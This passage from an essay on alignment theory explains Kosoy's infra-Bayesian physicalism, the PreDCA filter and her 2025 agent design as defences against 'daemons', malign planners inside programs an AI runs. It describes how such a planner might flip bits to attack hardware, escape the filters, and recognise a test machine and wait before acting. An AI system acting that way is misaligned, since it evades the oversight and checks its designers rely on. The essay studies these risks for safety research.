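Hardening closes only the channels that engineers know about. Terrisse describes the 131-B2, a machine that Bell Telephone built for the American military in the Second World War. It encrypted messages with a one-time pad, a method proven to be perfectly secret. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked whenever the machine was encrypting, and that the spikes revealed the original message. The engineers tried making all the spikes identical and making them all happen at once, but neither worked. Eventually, the army told its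 staff to control the area within about 30 metres of the machine.

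## Making the agent account for the dangers of its own computation

Encryption, quantilization and hardening protect the machine from programs the agent might run. Kosoy has also explored having the agent itself weigh the physical consequences of a program before running it. Her approach relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats the agent's computer as part of the world.

### Hypotheses about which programs are running

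The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which lets a hypothesis be a whole set S of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the action whose worst case within the set is best:

choose a to maximise the minimum, over P in S, of the utility that P predicts for a

Kosoy's motive for infra-Bayesianism is that the world is larger than the agent, so no hypothesis can describe all of it. On AXRP, she gave the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent has considered. A Bayesian learner's wrong assumptions about the odd bits can stop it from learning the rule for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the even bits and leave the odd ones unspecified.

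A physicalist hypothesis describes the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world together. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* introduced the "bridge transform", which determines from such a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical world would have been different if the program's output had been different. A calculator that adds 17 and 25 displays 42, and would have displayed 43 if the sum had been 43, so the universe is running that addition.

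Suppose there are only two programs, each with a one-bit output, and the true outputs are 0 and 1. The transform attaches to each state of the universe the set α of output pairs that the physical facts leave open:

- If neither program runs, α = {00, 01, 10, 11}.
- If only the first runs, α = {00, 01}.
- If both run, α = {01}.

The agent looks for its own source code among the running programs and expects to observe whatever inputs that code receives. This removes some strange hypotheses that a Cartesian agent finds simple. If someone throws a towel over a Cartesian agent's camera, the agent might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever the camera's pixels all go black. In a description of the whole universe, one camera's pixels have no special status, so a hypothesis that singles them out is very complicated and therefore improbable.

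Running a program on the envelope is now an event in the universe like any other. A hypothesis can specify that a certain program corrupts the memory of a certain chip, and the agent can take that damage into account when it plans. The theory makes it possible to express the danger, but doesn't determine how probable the agent should think it is.

The theory can also count a program as running when no chip is running it. Martín Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* points out that the transform detects which outputs the universe has information about. He imagines one program trying to prove a formal system consistent and another trying to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other can't, so a universe that runs only one of them also has information about the other's output.

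A daemon's attack depends on how a program computes its answer. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy requires that logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't. The hypothesis H, which returns a correct forecast while flipping bits, is logically equivalent to a harmless program that returns the same forecast. The list of running programs therefore includes both or neither, and the difference between them has to appear in the physical part of the agent's hypothesis.

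### PreDCA's filter

PreDCA, the protocol Kosoy later developed into Physicalist Superimitation, uses this theory to find out whom the AI should serve. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would do the following:

1. **Find the agents.** A program counts as an agent if it pursues some utility function much better than chance. The measure is roughly g = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well), so a program that only one random policy in 1,024 can match scores 10.
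2. **Find the precursors.** An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have acted in a way that would have prevented the AI from existing. The AI's programmers are precursors, for example.
3. **Classify them.** If some precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.
4. **Assist the humans.** In the hypotheses that remain, the AI infers what the human precursors want and acts on a combination of their utility functions. Kosoy later proposed picking out the user specifically, as the precursor in the closest two-way causal contact with the AI.

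The classification step is meant to remove malign hypotheses. If the AI is in a simulation, whoever built it could have chosen not to build it, which makes them precursors.

In April 2022, Kosoy claimed that the protocol deals with non-Cartesian daemons in the same way as Cartesian ones. A malign hypothesis could make a dangerous program look worth running, but the AI would discard the hypothesis before running the program. She said this assumes that a non-Cartesian attack requires an envelope action, meaning that the core has to start some program on the envelope before anything can go wrong, and that merely considering a hypothesis is safe.

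That assumption is hard to satisfy. In the electricity example, the learner ran H to score it, and running it carried out the attack. If the AI had to simulate a hypothesis to find out which agents it contained, the check itself could set off an attack. The core would have to recognise the agents from the hypothesis's description alone, but there is often no quicker way to find out what a complicated program does than to run it.

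The filter also seems to miss daemons that come from accurate hypotheses. A perfectly accurate model of the world might lead the AI to run a simulation that happens to contain a planner. That planner exists only because the AI chose to run the simulation, and Kosoy notes that the definition can't be used to detect an agent whose existence depends on the AI's own policy. So the planner doesn't count as a precursor, and the AI has no reason to discard the hypothesis that led to it.

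Kosoy herself worried that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. One difficulty is that if a hypothesis makes it certain that someone created the AI, supposing that they didn't contradicts the hypothesis. She suggested testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis instead. She also had no concrete plan for the classifier, which she thought would need ideas from outside computer science. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a rough model of human psychology wouldn't help much, since attackers could be very similar to humans. Soto's main worry is that the AI would still have to search an enormous space of hypotheses and use approximate methods to weed out the dangerous ones.

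Kosoy has suggested that the protocol might not need the filter. She conjectures an agreement theorem: if an AI and a user share a universe, observe each other closely and start with compatible beliefs, they will converge on compatible beliefs. A malign hypothesis would then survive only if the user ought to believe it too. She hasn't proved this, and she isn't sure whether the theorem would also require the two to have similar goals, which could make the argument circular. Even a proof might not be enough against non-Cartesian daemons, because a daemon might need to run only once, before beliefs converge, to attack the hardware.

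### A daemon in the learning procedure

In December 2022, Soto asked Kosoy whether every mesa-optimizer has to be inside a hypothesis. If the AI checked every possible hypothesis, the search procedure would be too simple to contain an agent. But a practical AI would need clever shortcuts for updating its hypotheses, and those shortcuts might contain an agent. That agent could favour hypotheses that describe the user slightly wrongly, or it could attack the computer directly.

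Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability "as a mathematical fact (if not proved then at least conjectured)", rather than relying on ad hoc shortcuts. She compared this to existing guarantees for support vector machines, a standard method of classification. She also hoped that the agreement theorem would rule out every undesirable hypothesis once its exact assumptions were established.

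She dealt with attacks on the computer separately. She assumed that the core isn't powerful enough to carry out such an attack alone, so any attack can be treated as a harmful side effect of running a program on the envelope. The designers could then choose the agent's prior, its starting beliefs, so that it is neither too afraid to run programs nor too confident that they are safe. Soto accepted the reply and said that he had misunderstood the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol.

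The convergence guarantee addresses Soto's worry about biased hypotheses better than his worry about hacking, since an algorithm could converge correctly while its computations disturbed the hardware. Protection against non-Cartesian daemons therefore depends almost entirely on the core being too weak to attack, and that assumption is hard to defend if the core is a large trained network.

### Neither too fearful nor too confident

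A simple calculation shows what the prior has to achieve. Suppose that each program the agent runs is worth 1 unit, and that the agent loses 10⁹ units if a program subverts the machine. If p is the probability of subversion per run, the expected value of a run is

1 − 10⁹p

Running programs is worthwhile only if p is below 10⁻⁹. The agent decides according to the risk it believes in, but its results depend on the true risk:

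| Believed risk | True risk | Agent's decision | Average result per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | Runs nothing, expecting to lose 999 | 0, when it could have gained 0.999 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | Runs everything, expecting to gain almost 1 | Loses 10 to subversion, for a net loss of 9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | Runs everything | Gains 0.999 |

The agent is overconfident in both of the last two rows, but its overconfidence does little harm once engineers have hardened its machine enough to reduce the true risk to 10⁻¹². Hardening doesn't help the fearful agent in the first row unless the designers also change its beliefs to reflect how well they have built its machine.

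The agent can't learn the true risk by trial, because it would need about three billion safe runs to be confident that p is below 10⁻⁹. If the true risk is 10⁻⁸, its chance of surviving that many runs is e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. The fearful agent never starts, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its fear. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy, describes the same problem in AIXI, which with some priors would repeat one harmless action forever because it feared that any other might kill it.

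Even three billion safe runs would be weak evidence that the next program is safe if the programs differed. Programs like those already tried would usually be harmless, but the next one might be the first to contain a capable planner. Designers could test programs on disconnected machines, where a subversion would do little harm. This would help them estimate how often ordinary programs cause memory faults, but a planner that could recognise the test machine might wait to act until it ran on another one.

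Worst-case reasoning makes the balance harder to strike. A Bayesian agent might be 99.99% sure that the risk is 10⁻¹⁵ and give a 0.01% chance to 10⁻⁶. Its average estimate would be about 10⁻¹⁰, so it would expect to gain 0.9 per run and go ahead. An infra-Bayesian agent relying on a hypothesis that allows any risk between those two numbers would plan for the worst case, 10⁻⁶, and run nothing. Its designers would need to exclude the higher risks from the hypothesis, which takes much stronger evidence than judging them unlikely does.

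Kosoy presented this kind of prior-shaping as a hope. Her one example of what an informed prior might contain is that the vast majority of programs won't hack the computer. She has not said where the exact numbers would come from.

### The 2025 design

In March 2025, Kosoy set out a definition of learning for physicalist agents that takes nearly the opposite approach to side effects. She observed that an agent can't in general learn about the physical universe by experiment, because of traps, but it can learn about mathematics that way if it has enough computing power and running programs is safe. Her design therefore gives the agent a fixed prior over physical universes and has it learn only what follows mathematically from that prior.

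The design has three modules. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer for thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses which programs the Simulator runs and studies the results. The Controller is another general-purpose computer, and the only module connected to the outside world. During training, the Learner works with the Simulator and finally writes a program for the Controller, which runs it during deployment. In Kosoy's earlier terms, the Learner resembles the core and the Simulator the envelope.

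In simplified form, the Learner succeeds if

average loss of the agent ≤ average loss of the best policy + ε(N)

where the averages cover training periods of every length up to N, and ε(N) shrinks to zero as N grows. This is a definition of success, not a proof that some algorithm achieves it.

The definition deliberately ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator. It compares policies by the consequences of the agent's outward behaviour, not those of the particular programs the Learner tried along the way. Kosoy's reason is that learning needs unlimited experiments, and an agent that had to account for the danger of each one usually couldn't carry them out. As a result, a program that flips bits during training doesn't affect the Learner's score, so the agent doesn't take this kind of attack into account.

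Kosoy acknowledged that the ignored side effects might produce non-Cartesian daemons but gave three reasons why they might not. Her main argument about training is that the Learner and Simulator receive no observations from outside, so nothing inside them is likely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack.

This is a real advantage. It also means operators could train the system on a completely disconnected machine and take out only the Controller's program. But the source-code daemon that Kosoy described in 2021 needs no outside data, only clues about the system's code, and the Learner in the 2025 design has access to its own source code. By her earlier classification, training is therefore at best class II.

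A daemon may learn more from the physical prior than from the code. If the prior only favours simple laws of physics, a daemon would still have to guess which of countless universes it was in, but the agent would also know almost nothing about Earth at the start of deployment. The more designers tell the agent about the real world, the more a planner in the Simulator can learn too. This conflicts with prior-shaping, because a prior that accurately describes which programs can corrupt which chips would help the agent avoid attacks but would also help a daemon carry them out.

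Kosoy argues that any danger during deployment would come from the algorithm the Controller runs, not from the details of its implementation, and the agent does take that algorithm into account when it chooses. This argument covers harmful commands, but it may not cover hardware attacks, because the definition seems to compare Controller programs only by the actions they would output. If so, the definition misses hardware attacks, as an ordinary regret bound does.

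She also suggested that the agent might modify itself to become safer, and that designers could give it the means to do so, though she said this would probably require careful prior-shaping. Self-modification would also come too late for a daemon that had acted during training, since the Controller takes its first action only after training.

There appears to be no published work since March 2025 that proves a learning algorithm meets this definition, or that turns any of the three reasons into a theorem.

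### Objections to the theory

Matolcsi's broader criticism is that infra-Bayesianism has produced many definitions and conjectures but few theorems showing that its agents do better than AIXI. He considers traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a realistic agent, and infra-Bayesianism wasn't created to deal with them. That would take a separate theory, and when Matolcsi wrote, Kosoy had only unexplored ideas for one. A non-Cartesian attack is a trap, so a defence against daemons needs the results about traps that infra-Bayesianism lacks.

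Matolcsi also doubts that real AIs will resemble the idealised agents closely enough for theorems about them to matter. He argues that a better theory of ideal decision-making would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon. Kosoy answers that researchers need to complete the theory of agents before they can be confident about any approach to alignment, and that at this stage they learn more from working out the mathematics than from informal philosophical argument. She doesn't think building safer agents out of language models is a viable route. But if Matolcsi is right about the machines people will build, even a complete solution for physicalist agents would leave those machines exposed to non-Cartesian daemons.

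The best-known objection is to the monotonicity principle, which in the original theory prevents an agent from assigning negative value to the running of any program. Matolcsi's *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates this with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it acts as if countless copies of that torture already exist. If further copies of the same suffering add little harm, the agent creates and tortures the person for the sake of the ice cream.

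For daemons, the principle means that designers can't simply penalise the agent whenever a hostile program runs. The loss of 10⁹ in the calculation above would have to consist of good things that the subversion prevented. That loss might deter the agent from a catastrophe that ended human life, but it wouldn't include any suffering the daemon caused.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent allows for the possibility that anything at all is being simulated somewhere. The original theory allows for this because doing so gives the mathematics useful properties, but she doesn't know whether those properties are necessary. She also stressed that she isn't proposing to build a powerful autonomous AI on the present version of the theory. One alternative she has sketched treats the user as a Cartesian agent, so that the AI's goals can depend on what the user does and observes.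 Another changes the bridge transform so that a program counts as running only if the hypothesis includes a reason why it must be running.

Removing the principle from the agent's values doesn't remove a related limit on what the agent can learn. Kosoy thinks that even in the revised theory, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that a program is not running. The agent could therefore discover a daemon by observation but could never become confident that there wasn't one.
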